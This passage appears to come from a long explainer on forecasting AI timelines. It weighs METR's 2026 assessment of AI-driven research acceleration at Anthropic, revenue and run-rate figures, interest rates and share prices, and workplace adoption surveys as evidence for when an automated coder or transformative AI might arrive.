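But the exaggeration may be growing. METR suspects that Anthropic's staff answer by imagining how long their current tasks would take without AI. As the models improve, people take on more tasks that are worth doing only because AI makes them quick, so the gap between the estimated speedup and the added value widens. The true doubling time could therefore be longer than 3.5 months.

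### METR's assessment of Anthropic

Forecasters can avoid some of these problems by measuring the models instead of the people who make them. If AI is speeding up AI research, each year should bring more progress than the last. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November 2026, gave the first detailed outside estimate of such acceleration at a leading lab.

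METR's staff, equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, from 12 August to 29 October. They interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. This access went well beyond what outsiders usually get, and included test scores for unreleased models. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) notes that METR did not try those models itself. Anthropic could also refuse individual requests. METR took no payment, but Anthropic provided free use of its models for the work.

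METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Well-specified tasks are those where someone can state the goal clearly and grade the result. Most, but not all, of the team agreed.

The published part of the case relies on AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score per model. METR compared how quickly the scores rose before and after October 2025. The news site Bot Mutiny reports most of the results in *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

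| Estimate | Pace since October 2025, relative to before |
|---|---|
| Main analysis of AECI | 1.9x (95% interval 1.5x to 2.8x) |
| Range across other ways of doing the analysis | 1.1x to 2.9x |
| Including models from all developers | 1.4x |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2x, though 1.3x or 3x would not have surprised it |

The 95% interval understates the uncertainty because it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the choice of which models to include. METR also had to assume how the difficulty of the benchmark tasks is distributed, and different assumptions gave accelerations from 1.1x to 2.9x. Most of these assumptions fitted the data about equally well. An estimate of 1.1x would mean almost no acceleration, so the public benchmark figures alone do not establish a doubling.

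The newer, unreleased models make a lasting change more likely, and including them raised the estimate from about 1.7x to 1.9x. Mowshowitz points out that with public models alone, one could argue that Anthropic made a single jump with Mythos and then continued at the old rate.

The evidence comes from one lab, which matters because the figure for all developers together is lower, at 1.4x. To explain the difference, METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, so that some of the apparent speed-up is a correction, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. Anthropic may also have had a slow period before late 2025, which would make the later pace look faster by comparison.

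Evidence from a single lab can be enough to forecast the Automated Coder, because only one leading company has to reach that milestone. It is much weaker evidence about AI progress as a whole, since a researcher who studies one company during an unusually good year will tend to overestimate the trend.

#### How much of it is due to AI

METR's best guess, which it described as substantially uncertain, was that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. If the pace has risen from 1 to 1.9, 80% of the extra 0.9 is about 0.7, so the acceleration due to AI is about 1.7x.

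METR was confident that training compute had not grown faster than before, which rules out the most obvious alternative explanation. It thought that causes other than AI had probably played a large part in late 2025 and that AI had become the main cause since then. Anthropic employees disagreed about the cause. One told METR that people used to skip experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that they now tried far more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

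AI was mostly helping people do research. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, though researchers described "signs of life". This fits badly with the 12x figure in the staff polls, at least if 12x means an Automated Coder is only four months away.

#### What Anthropic withheld

Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR could say where a redaction mattered to its conclusions. Anthropic said the details could help other developers go faster, which is plausible, since a description of what speeds up research would help any researcher.

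Outsiders can therefore check the benchmark range of 1.1x to 2.9x, but not METR's reasons for settling near 2x or for giving AI 80% of the credit, so they have to treat those two figures as expert testimony. METR showed some independence in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), where it openly criticised the redactions and thought it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed its own early warning threshold in July. But it wrote that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, so people who saw all of it might still disagree.

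Despite these gaps, the assessment surprised many people who follow the subject closely, and several forecasters moved their predicted dates earlier. According to Mowshowitz, Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15x to 1.3x this year.

### Cotra's reading: ten days' work in one

A doubling of progress implies a much larger uplift for the people doing the research. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), published the day after the assessment, estimates how much larger. Cotra works at METR but had not worked on the assessment or seen its redacted parts. The estimate has three steps.

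1. AI progress comes from more training compute and from better software, meaning improved algorithms and designs. If compute keeps growing at its old rate, software has to improve more than twice as fast for the total to double. Suppose that each normally supplies half of the progress. Software then has to go three times as fast, because half of 3 plus half of 1 is 2. If software normally supplies two-thirds, it has to go 2.5 times as fast. Cotra used 2x to 3x, to allow for doubt about the size of the acceleration and AI's share of it.
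2. Better software takes researchers' work and also compute for experiments. Cotra assumed that the two matter equally, so that the speed of software progress is proportional to √(labour × experiment compute). If the compute does not change, labour has to rise by the square of the speed-up, which is 4x to 9x.
3. Faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner, and later ones take more work. Keeping up the doubled pace for several months therefore takes still more labour, perhaps 10x in all.

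Cotra compares this to giving every researcher ten days for each day that passes outside the company. That is a bigger gain than giving each of them nine assistants, because ten people rarely get ten times as much done as one.

She noted that 10x is surprisingly close to the 12x from the staff polls. The agreement is some evidence for the estimates, since one figure starts from test scores and the other from people's impressions. But it is weaker than it looks, because the polls asked about speed, and METR's survey suggests that speed overstates value. If the ratio of speed to value is the same for Anthropic's staff as for the people in that survey, 12x in speed would be about 6x to 8x in value. That is still within Cotra's range of 4x to 9x, so the two estimates roughly agree.

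The same steps work in the other direction. If labour becomes four times as productive, the rate of software progress doubles, and total progress rises to 1.5 times its usual rate if software normally supplies half of it. Staff can therefore feel that AI has transformed their work while the models improve only somewhat faster, and a forecast should never treat a productivity uplift as the speedup in overall progress.

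Cotra then argued that the gains could compound, because faster research produces better models, which speed up research again. A naive extrapolation, in her words, "implies superintelligence within a year". For that to happen, each round of improvement must speed up research enough to outweigh the growing difficulty of finding new ideas, and there must be enough compute.

### Whether compute becomes the bottleneck

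An idea for a better algorithm is of little use until someone has tested it, and testing requires chips. If experiments are the limiting step, faster researchers will just spend more time waiting for chips. Some economists hold a strong version of this view, that extra labour achieves almost nothing unless compute grows with it.

*Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026) treats METR's assessment as evidence against the strong version. Labour at Anthropic grew much faster than before, but compute did not. Progress still roughly doubled, when under the strong version it should hardly have changed.

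The economist Tadepalli (2026) argues in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* that much of the speedup attributed to AI came from giving researchers more compute for experiments. A company has a strong incentive to do this when AI makes its researchers faster. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute, but Tadepalli's argument is about experiment compute. If experiment compute grew in step with AI's uplift, AI's own share of the acceleration falls below half.

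Tadepalli uses a formula of Greenblatt's in which software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. If both inputs grow by the same factor, labour accounts for 55% of the speed-up and compute for 45%. Taking 55% of METR's 80% leaves roughly 44% for AI.

Davidson and Tadepalli disagree about how fast Anthropic's compute for experiments has grown, and Anthropic has not published the figure. If Tadepalli is right, the assessment is much weaker evidence about what happens when labour grows much faster than compute, because that would not have happened yet. The acceleration would still be real, but continuing it would require more and more chips, which companies can't copy the way they copy software.

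Davidson also thinks that compute could become a bottleneck later even if it isn't one now. Some algorithms may only help at larger scales, and researchers would need bigger training runs to discover them. He therefore updated strongly towards AI soon automating all of AI research, but only moderately towards an explosive acceleration afterwards. Lorica reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. That counts against Davidson's worry in the short run, though Anthropic redacted the details.

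If compute becomes the bottleneck, uplift should keep rising while the pace of model improvement levels off. Suppose uplift doubles from 10x to 20x in the coming months. Cotra's formula, ignoring the growing difficulty of new ideas, implies that software progress would go from about 3x to 4.2x its old speed, and total progress from 2x to about 2.6x. With a hard limit on compute, total progress would stay near 2x. Both 2x and 2.6x lie inside METR's current interval of 1.5x to 2.8x, so it would probably take many more months of test scores to tell them apart.

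## The view that revenue is the more reliable measure

Anthropic kept most of the evidence about its research speed out of METR's published assessment, but it had to publish its revenue when it filed to go public in October 2026. Some forecasters think revenue is better evidence anyway, because it does not depend on what staff believe about their own speed.

Customers can stop paying for a tool that doesn't work. In *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, Wiblin argues that it is hard to get people to spend tens of billions of dollars on something they find useless, and calls the claim that AI is only a toy "effectively a dead argument". Revenue is also harder to game than a benchmark. A developer can raise a model's score by training it on problems like those in the test, without making it more useful, but businesses are unlikely to keep renewing a contract just because the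 model scores well.

Revenue also covers every kind of work that people pay for, including work that nobody has written a test for. But the total can be the same whether nearly all the money comes from programmers or it comes from across the whole economy.

Anthropic's revenue partly measures usage, because many customers pay according to how much they use. The number of customers paying $100,000 or more rose from just over 950 to over 11,900 in a year, according to *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped to an $81 Billion* (Ehsan, 2026).

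### What "annualised" means

Most headlines give annualised revenue, also called the run rate. This is the revenue of a recent short period scaled up to a year, and the simplest version multiplies one month's sales by 12. Anthropic uses a slightly different formula, which Willison (2026) quoted from Reuters Breakingviews in May and the company's filing later confirmed:

annualised revenue = 13 × usage fees for the last 28 days + 12 × monthly subscription fees

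Suppose a hypothetical company collects $2 billion in usage fees over 28 days and $0.5 billion a month in subscriptions. Its annualised revenue is (13 × $2 billion) + (12 × $0.5 billion) = $32 billion. If usage fees are 10% higher over the next 28 days, the figure rises to $34.6 billion, although the company has collected only $0.2 billion more.

A growing company's run rate is therefore higher than the revenue in its accounts. Anthropic's accounts show $16.96 billion for the third quarter of 2026, or about $68 billion a year, but its run rate on 31 October was about $81 billion. Anthropic warns in the filing that nobody has independently verified the run rate, that holidays can change it, and that it is not a forecast.

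### How the forecasts compare

Anthropic's revenue was $4.73 billion in the first quarter of 2026, according to Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money*, and $11.56 billion in the second. *Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT* (Franzen, 2026) reports first-half revenue of $16.3 billion, up from $1.16 billion a year earlier. Revenue grew by 144% in the second quarter and 47% in the third.

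OpenAI's figures are less certain. In late September, news outlets reported that its annualised revenue was $68 billion. About two weeks later, the Financial Times cited documents for OpenAI's financial backers that showed a figure close to $50 billion, according to Digital Journal's *OpenAI revenue gap report rattles AI stocks* (2026). Anyone who updated on the first figure used a number about 36% too high.

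OpenAI expected revenue to rise 40% by the end of the year, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI's Revenue in September Was Lower Than Previously Reported* (2026). But EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026) reported no growth in the following two months and quarterly performance nearly 20% below the company's projections. Revenue had risen nearly 50% to $10 billion in the third quarter, according to The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter*.

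The latest run rates add up to about $131 billion. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compares results with several earlier forecasts, including those of superforecasters, the people with the best records at predicting geopolitical events. The table adds a projection Wiblin made in July.

| Source of forecast | What it covers | Forecast | Latest figure |
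|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | $90 billion | About $131 billion |
| *AI 2027* | Largest AI company, September 2026 | $38 billion | About $65 billion |
| Wiblin | OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | Over $200 billion | About $131 billion |
| Todd | Frontier AI revenue, end of 2026 | $225 billion | About $131 billion for the two companies |

The two companies had already passed the superforecasters' figure by July, when Epoch AI's company data put them at $100 billion. The $65 billion is Todd's estimate for Anthropic. Ehsan calculated a higher figure from the filing, $71 billion at the end of September.

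The two highest forecasts now look too high. When Wiblin made his projection, the companies' combined revenue had been growing at an annual rate of 1,600% for three months. To reach $200 billion by the end of December, they would have to add nearly $70 billion to their latest figures, and Anthropic added only $10 billion in October.

Kokotajlo said that fourfold revenue growth in 2026 would be evidence for shorter timelines. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together had annualised revenue of about $30.5 billion in December 2025, and OpenAI and Anthropic alone have now passed four times that total. However, most of this growth came in the first half of the year, and a forecaster who looks only at the annual total will miss the slowdown.

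### From revenue to a date

The AI Futures Project uses revenue to predict when an Automated Coder will arrive. It starts from the relation between the leading developer's annualised revenue and the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). So far, revenue has grown tenfold for every 15 points:

future revenue = current revenue × 10^(ECI points gained ÷ 15)

The group then guesses the leading company's revenue when it first reaches the milestone. The formula converts that revenue to an ECI score, and the group's model estimates when AI will reach that score. Using ECI instead of extrapolating revenue directly lets the model account for slower data-centre construction, or for AI speeding up research.

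In August the model had ECI rising by 15 points a year. If a tenfold rise in revenue took 15 points, revenue would grow tenfold every year. Anthropic's revenue had grown that fast for several years, but the group expected a slowdown and assumed that revenue would multiply by 5 to 7 each year. With ECI still rising by 15 points a year, a tenfold rise in revenue then takes 18 to 21 points.

The table shows how much the date depends on these choices. It starts from Anthropic's $81 billion run rate at the end of October and holds growth constant. The revenue levels are illustrative. The last column uses Anthropic's actual growth rate since May, when its run rate was $47 billion.

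| Revenue at the milestone | 10x a year | 7x a year | 5x a year | 3.7x a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $500 billion | August 2027 | October 2027 | December 2027 | March 2028 |
| $1 trillion | December 2027 | February 2028 | May 2028 | October 2028 |
| $3 trillion | May 2028 | September 2028 | January 2029 | August 2029 |

Raising the guess from $500 billion to $3 trillion delays the milestone by nine months at the fastest pace and by well over a year at the slowest. The slowdown in growth matters about as much. Recent growth has been below even the group's cautious range. The rise from the second quarter to the third equals about 4.6x a year, and October's rise in the run rate equals about 4.9x. Revenue growth on its own points to somewhat later dates than the group assumed in August, although METR's assessment moved the group's overall forecast earlier.

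Revenue at the milestone is very hard to guess. Suppose employers spend $1.5 trillion a year on programmers. A company with an AI that could replace them all might charge half of that, $750 billion. If competitors had similar systems, the price might fall to a twentieth of what employers spend, $75 billion, which is less than Anthropic earns now. The leading company might also use an Automated Coder internally for months before selling it, so revenue would lag behind the milestone.

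In August, the group's three methods (time horizons, uplift and revenue) gave similar dates, which made Kokotajlo somewhat more confident. But the forecasters had chosen the inputs to all three. Although they tried not to look at the results while choosing, they acknowledged that their existing views might have influenced them unconsciously. The agreement is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between three independent measurements would be.

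### What else moves revenue

Revenue can grow without any improvement in the models. Wiblin reports that Anthropic's gross margin on running its models rose from 38% to over 70% in the year to May 2026, though people disagree about which costs to include. At a 38% margin, a company takes in $1.61 in revenue for each dollar it spends on serving customers. At 70% it takes in $3.33, about twice as much. Anthropic's second-quarter revenue grew nearly fifteenfold between 2025 and 2026. If those margins are right, its spending on serving customers grew only about sevenfold, and higher margins account for the remaining factor of about two.

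Higher margins can be evidence of better models, because customers will pay more for a more useful model. But they can also come from cheaper ways of running the models, or from a shortage of chips that lets sellers charge more.

Revenue also depends on how much of its computing power a company gives to customers. Moving chips from research to customers raises revenue now but slows work on the next model. A company close to automating its research might move chips back to research, where they would be more valuable to it, and its revenue would then flatten as the milestone approached. Anthropic has partly eased this trade-off by buying more compute. It spent $5 billion on short-term compute in the third quarter, which turned the previous quarter's $974 million operating profit into a $567 million loss, according to *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*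 (Rijo, 2026).

Resale makes developers' revenues hard to compare. If a customer pays $100 for a model through a cloud platform that keeps $20, one developer might report $100 of revenue and another $80. Large investors can also be customers. PitchBook (2026) describes Amazon and Google as both Anthropic's largest shareholders and its largest sources of revenue, so a change of strategy at either company could reduce both Anthropic's funding and its sales. Anthropic also spends some of the two companies' investment on their cloud services, which inflates demand for cloud computing more directly than it inflates Anthropic's own revenue.

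A developer can also grow by taking customers from a rival. When the leading company does this, its revenue rises but the combined revenue of all developers stays the same. Combined revenue is the better measure of how useful AI has become. The AI Futures Project uses the leading company's revenue, which is a better indicator of which company can afford the next large training run.

Finally, the size of a market limits how far revenue can grow. Wiblin calculated in July that Anthropic's revenue would equal the world's GDP by early 2028 if its recent growth continued, so that growth was unlikely to last. Anthropic warns in its filing that growth in its run rate will slow, possibly sharply. Slower growth can mean that the models have stopped improving quickly, or that the company has already reached the customers who were easiest to win.

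### Interest rates and share prices

Revenue measures what customers pay for today's AI, while market prices could in principle reflect what investors expect from future AI. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish argued in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and real interest rates* (2023) that the best price to watch is the long-term real interest rate, the return on lending after inflation.

They started from a standard formula in economics:

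real interest rate = impatience + θ × expected growth in consumption

Here θ measures how quickly extra consumption loses value as people get richer. If impatience is 1%, θ is 1 and people expect 2% growth, the real rate is 3%. If they expect AI to bring 30% growth, they have little reason to save because they will be far richer later, so the real rate has to rise to about 31% before they will save. Expecting AI to kill everyone also raises the rate, because people save less when they may not live to spend the money. A 5% yearly risk of extinction adds about five percentage points.

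Short timelines therefore imply high real interest rates, whether AI turns out well or catastrophically. At the end of 2022, however, investors could lend to the US government for 30 years at a real rate of only about 1.6%. Chow and colleagues concluded that markets did not expect transformative AI within those 30 years. Investors who did expect it could bet on rates rising.

One reply is that the investors who set bond prices may not have thought about transformative AI, and the people who have thought about it control too little money to move the market. Their bet on higher rates also pays off only if rates rise while money is still useful to them. A deeper objection is that expecting transformative AI could make people save more. Workers who think AI will take their wages may want to own as much capital as possible before that happens, and the formula leaves this out because it treats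 everyone as sharing equally in the growth.

*Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025) examined bond yields around major model releases in 2023 and 2024. On average, long-term yields fell and stayed lower for weeks. Under the standard formula, this would mean that the releases made investors expect less growth or a lower risk of catastrophe, which is a strange response to better AI. The sample was small, but the result suggests caution in inferring timelines from interest rates. Low rates are some evidence against short timelines, but government borrowing and central banks also affect rates, so the likelihood ratio is probably modest.

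The rent for AI chips is a narrower signal and easier to interpret. The price of a given amount of computing fell by about 30% a year over the past decade, but Wiblin reports that the rent for Nvidia's H100, a chip from 2022, rose by 50% between December 2025 and July 2026. Demand for AI was outgrowing the supply of chips, even though supply was tripling every year. This is good evidence that people find current models useful, but weaker evidence about when AI will automate research.

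Share prices are harder to interpret than either. Faster growth raises future profits, but higher interest rates reduce what those profits are worth today. Competition may also pass most of the gains on to customers. Anthropic's planned price range valued it at about $1 trillion in November, and bankers reportedly expected up to $1.5 trillion. Several entries in the table of dates imply that its revenue would reach $1 trillion a year by 2028. With a 20% profit margin and a price of 20 times profits, it would then be worth $4 trillion. The planned price therefore suggests that investors thought such growth possible but unlikely.

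AI shares fell on 8 October after the lower figure for OpenAI's revenue came out, according to International Business Times. The fall is evidence that investors became less confident about AI companies' profits. It is very weak evidence that AI's abilities had stopped improving, because the news was about sales rather than abilities.

A long fall in share prices could still delay the milestone. Anthropic has committed to $895.4 billion of compute. If its revenue does not grow fast enough to pay for that, it will need investors who are still willing to supply the rest.

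## The view that adoption at work sets the pace

A company can pay for AI and still organise its work almost as it did before. The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, April 2025) that this is why AI will take decades to transform the economy. They use "normal" to mean comparable to electricity or the internet, not trivial. Narayanan accepts that AI is a transformation on the scale of the industrial revolution, so his main disagreement with people who have short timelines is over when it will happen.

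### The case for decades

Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish four stages between a new method and a changed economy, and they think each has its own speed limit. The examples below come from the slides for Narayanan's World Bank talk, *AI as Normal Technology*.

| Stage | Example | What we should see if they are right |
|---|---|---|
| Methods | Large language models | Test scores keep rising quickly |
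| Products | An AI code editor | Dependable products arrive well after the high scores |
| Adoption | People making simple apps with AI | Many people try AI early, but most use it for only a few tasks |
| Adaptation | Extreme personalisation | Firms, professions and laws take decades to reorganise |

Adaptation is the slowest stage because it usually needs many people to agree. A worker can learn to use a chatbot on their own, but a hospital can't change who is liable for a diagnosis unless insurers, regulators and courts agree. Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of air traffic control, which still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology although everyone can see the harm caused by the delay.

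Unreliability partly explains the gap between methods and products. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a July 2026 keynote at a leading machine learning conference, Narayanan described tests of models that three leading companies had released over about two years. Accuracy rose sharply in that time, but reliability rose by only five or ten percentage points. An agent with 70% accuracy might always succeed on the same 70% of tasks, so a firm could safely hand those over. Or it might fail unpredictably 30% of the time on any task, so someone would have to check all its work. Narayanan said none of the agent benchmarks his team looked at distinguished between these two cases.

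He also argued that AI speeds up parts of a job that were not the bottleneck. Software engineers decide what to build, write the code, and then test it, deliver it and take responsibility for it. Writing the code was only about a third of the work, so even if AI wrote it instantly, the whole job would be at most 1.5 times as fast. Similarly, a computer can suggest a drug in an afternoon, but clinical trials often take 10 to 15 years.

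Narayanan's boldest claim is that today's models are already good enough to transform the economy. Even if they stopped improving tomorrow, he thinks firms would spend a couple of decades connecting them to existing systems, supplying them with the unwritten knowledge of each profession and getting outdated rules changed. If he is right, the timing depends on how quickly firms do this work rather than on new laboratory results.

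A forecaster who accepts this view should barely react to news about models. In September 2025, a guide in the pair's newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, said that readers who had adopted the view after GPT-5 disappointed them might not have understood it. The view does not depend on model progress stalling, so neither a weak release nor a breakthrough is much evidence about whether it is true. In Bayesian terms, the likelihood ratio is about 1 in both cases.

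That goes too far, because better models can loosen some of the limits. Reliability depends on the model and the software around it, and developers work on both. A capable agent could also do much of the tedious work of connecting to a company's old databases. Courts and clinical trials are much better examples of limits that developers can't remove. The estimate that code is a third of the job is also hard to reconcile with Cotra's estimate that Anthropic's researchers get about ten days' work done in one, though an AI company may be an unusual workplace.

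The events of autumn 2026 have not changed the pair's minds. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) announced a new research organisation, STABL, in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* on 10 November, the day the AI Futures Project moved its forecasts to 2027. They expect AI's abilities to keep improving quickly, but still think the speed of human and organisational change will limit the pace more. They plan to measure both how AI spreads and how close it is to improving itself.

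### What the adoption figures count

Published figures for AI use at work range from about 6% to over 40%, mostly because they count different things.

| What the figure counts | Figure | Period |
|---|---|---|
| US firms that used AI in any business function | Just over 21% | Second quarter of 2026 |
| The same, with each firm weighted by its number of employees | 32% | November 2025 to January 2026 |
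| Individuals who use generative AI for work | About 41% | November 2025 |
| Work tasks done with AI's help | 5.7% | End of 2025 |

#### Firms

The figures for firms come from the Business Trends and Outlook Survey, which the US Census Bureau runs every two weeks. It asks a nationally representative sample of businesses whether they have used AI in the past two weeks and whether they expect to in the next six months. The Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports that between 17% and 20% of businesses surveyed from December 2025 to early May 2026 said they had used it. The trade publication TechInformed reports the slightly higher second-quarter figure, citing a paper by the US Bureau of Economic Analysis.

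A change in the survey's wording complicates comparisons over time in this series. Until November 2025 the Census Bureau asked about AI used "in producing goods or services", and since then it has asked about AI in any business function. A furniture maker that uses a chatbot only to write advertisements might have answered no before the change and yes after it. The share was around 9% in mid-2025, according to the Federal Reserve (2026), and about 18% at the end of the year. Dror Poleg plots the two wordings as separate lines so that readers do not mistake the jump for growth.

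The wording affected headlines too. In November 2025, The Economist's *Investors expect AI use to soar. That's not happening* used the old question to estimate that the employment-weighted share had fallen by a percentage point to 11%. At about the same time, the new question produced the 32% in the table, from the Census working paper *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*. Actual adoption could not have tripled in a few weeks.

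The share of firms using AI has risen under each wording of the survey question. Allen (2026), in *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, a note for the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, found that it grew by 68% in the year to September 2025. Under the new wording, it rose from 18% around the turn of the year to just over 21% in the second quarter, an annual growth rate of roughly 45%. That would be a slowdown, but two data points are weak evidence of a trend.

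Firms have recently been good at predicting their own use of AI. At the end of 2025, just over 20% expected to be using it within six months, which was very close to what happened. They were too optimistic in 2023, when they expected the share to grow by more than a quarter over six months and it grew by 14%. Firms' six-month forecasts are therefore a usable leading indicator of adoption itself.

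#### Workers and tasks

Large firms are more likely than small ones to use AI, so the share is higher when firms are weighted by number of employees. The 32% means that firms employing about a third of workers used AI somewhere, but the share of workers who used it could be smaller, since a firm can answer yes if only one person in its marketing department did.

The 41% comes from the Real-Time Population Survey, which asks individuals. It is higher than the 32% of workers who would use AI if every employee of the AI-using firms did. Some of the gap may come from differences in who answers and what period they have in mind. But the gap also suggests that many people use chatbots for work at firms that report no AI use, perhaps because the manager who fills in the form doesn't know about it.

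Having used AI for work is very different from relying on it. Todd reports that AI assisted with 5.7% of work tasks at the end of 2025, when most forecasters had expected 4%. Todd does not explain the method behind this figure, so it is more useful for comparison with the forecasts than as an exact measurement. If the 41% who use AI for work did all of the AI-assisted tasks, they used it for about one in seven of their own tasks.

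Narayanan and Kapoor predict this pattern of wide but shallow use for the adoption stage. Their guide gives further examples. Almost a year after OpenAI added "thinking" models to ChatGPT, fewer than 1% of users used them on any given day. In a 2024 survey, most American doctors said they used AI, but this included transcribing dictated notes. Only about 12% asked it for a second opinion on a diagnosis, up from 11% the year before.

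On the other hand, the forecasters who expected 4% were too low, so adoption, like test scores, has exceeded expectations. Todd's own forecast was 12% by 2027, which would mean the share doubling about every two years. At that rate, it would pass half of all work tasks in about 2032. Growth usually slows as the easy cases run out, and helping with a task is a much smaller change than reorganising a firm. Even so, these numbers don't obviously point to several decades.

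#### Chat and delegated work

Surveys rarely show whether a person asked AI a quick question or handed it a whole job. The Anthropic Economic Index comes closer to showing this because it uses records of what people do with Claude. Its January 2026 edition introduced the basic method, in which Claude answers set questions about anonymised transcripts, such as how complex the task was, how much freedom Claude had and whether it succeeded. Earlier editions sampled a single week, while the June edition, Anthropic (2026), samples some conversations every day.

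Anthropic rates Claude's freedom to make decisions on a scale from 1 to 5. The average was 0.37 points higher in Claude Code, its tool for longer agentic work, than in its Chat and Cowork products. About two-thirds of that gap came from people delegating more of the same kinds of task, and the rest came from differences in what they were producing. When people wrote a blog post, the median conversation in Chat or Cowork had 13 rounds of back-and-forth, while the median Claude Code session had one human prompt.

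A shift from the first way of working to the second could change an office a great deal without changing any of the figures in the table above. A firm that used AI for emails last year and delegates whole projects to it this year would answer yes in both years when asked whether it uses AI.

But the index covers only Claude's users, so it can't be used to measure how much of the economy's work AI does. Anthropic also surveyed about 9,700 of those users, and over a third expected AI to be able to do most or nearly all of their work tasks within a year. Their expectations are a poor guide to the average workplace, because about 30% of the respondents had computing or mathematical jobs, compared with 4% of American workers, and Anthropic left out people who rarely used Claude.

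### Faster than computers and the internet?

People who expect a quick transformation often say that AI is spreading faster than any earlier technology. A popular chart shows ChatGPT reaching 100 million users in about two months, far sooner than Instagram, Spotify or Netflix. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that social networks are of little use until people's friends have joined, that Spotify was at first invitation-only, and that Netflix charged a subscription. The chart also stops after two months, before anyone could have reorganised their work. ChatGPT apparently took about another year to reach 200 million users, though that doesn't show how fast it has grown since.

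The September 2025 edition of Anthropic's index, by Appel, McCrory and colleagues, provides better evidence. They found that AI use was concentrated in a few regions and a few kinds of task, as early use of twentieth-century technologies had been, but was spreading faster and more intensely. Anthropic sells AI and so has an interest in this conclusion, but the conclusion is plausible.

A strict comparison would use the same measure for computers, the internet and AI, such as the share of workers who use each one weekly, at the same number of years after launch. Even then, AI would have a head start. An office that wanted computers in the 1980s had to buy them, and a household that wanted the internet in the 1990s often had to buy a computer first, but people can open a chatbot on a machine they already own. The guide concedes that this has probably sped up AI's spread slightly, and that it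 makes adoption feel much faster because everyone has to decide about each new feature as soon as it comes out.

Whichever side is right, AI should therefore outpace computers most easily in reaching first use. Comparing how long AI and computers took to get from first use to reorganised work would show which side is right, but it is too early to do this for AI. In July Narayanan thought this reorganisation had hardly begun.

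### Research first, workplaces later

The main reply to Narayanan and Kapoor is that AI could automate AI research inside a few companies while most offices carry on as before. Those companies don't need to persuade a regulator, they can replace their old systems, and their staff already use AI for most of their code. The resulting AI would be much stronger and might then get through the later stages far faster than people could.

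Cotra (2026), in *Takeoff speeds rule everything around me*, suspects that many people who worry little about AI have come to expect very capable AI soon but its effects on the world much later. To bring out the disagreement, Cotra suggests imagining that in 2028 AI can do all the intellectual work of scientists and engineers in fields such as batteries, materials and robotics, and asking how many years of progress, at the old rate, those fields would then make in each calendar year.

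- On a fast view, AI improves itself to far beyond human level within months, with little visible change in physical technology. Centuries of progress then follow in months or less.
- On a slower view, AI also has to automate the factories and chip plants it depends on. The world still changes beyond recognition within years, and physical signs appear before AI can do all of science.
- On the sceptical view, research goes modestly faster, or AI merely keeps it from slowing down.

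Low adoption today fits all three views, so it isn't evidence against the fast view, which predicts that workplaces will look ordinary until very late. A rapid spread of robots and automated factories would be more informative, because the slower view predicts that this will happen early.

Narayanan replies that "self-improvement" could mean very different things. At one extreme, AI tries many small changes to a model's design and keeps those that work, which software has done for years. At the other, it replaces the creativity of hundreds of thousands of researchers worldwide. He expects the near-term version to improve qualities that are easy to measure, such as speed and cost. Kapoor and colleagues report the first results from a project to test open-ended research, in which expert reviewers clearly rejected the papers that AI agents wrote. Even so, the 2025 guide acknowledges that the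 whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI does begin to improve itself.

Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* centres on whether a company can build such AI without leaving the lab. Slow adoption would also slow the technology if models can learn the unwritten parts of a job only by doing it in real workplaces, but not if they can learn enough from artificial tasks and the labs' own work.

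The value of adoption data therefore depends on the milestone. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a forecaster gives a 25% chance of an Automated Coder by the end of 2028 and a 25% chance of transformative AI by the end of 2032. Firms' use of AI then stays below 30% throughout 2027. The forecaster thinks this had a 70% chance of happening if the coder arrives by the end of 2028 and an 80% chance if it does not, so the first forecast falls only to about 23%. For transformative AI, the chances might be 30% and 80%, because an economy about to change that much should probably be using AI widely by 2027. The second forecast then falls to about 11%.

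A Superhuman AI Researcher is like the Automated Coder in this respect, since one company is enough to reach the milestone and only adoption inside AI companies is closely relevant. Top-Expert-Dominating AI is an intermediate case. It is defined by what AI could do, so offices might be slow to adopt it. But if firms keep handing ordinary remote jobs to AI and then taking them back because it makes mistakes, that is evidence that the milestone is further off than test scores suggest.

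## The view that a few missing abilities decide the matter

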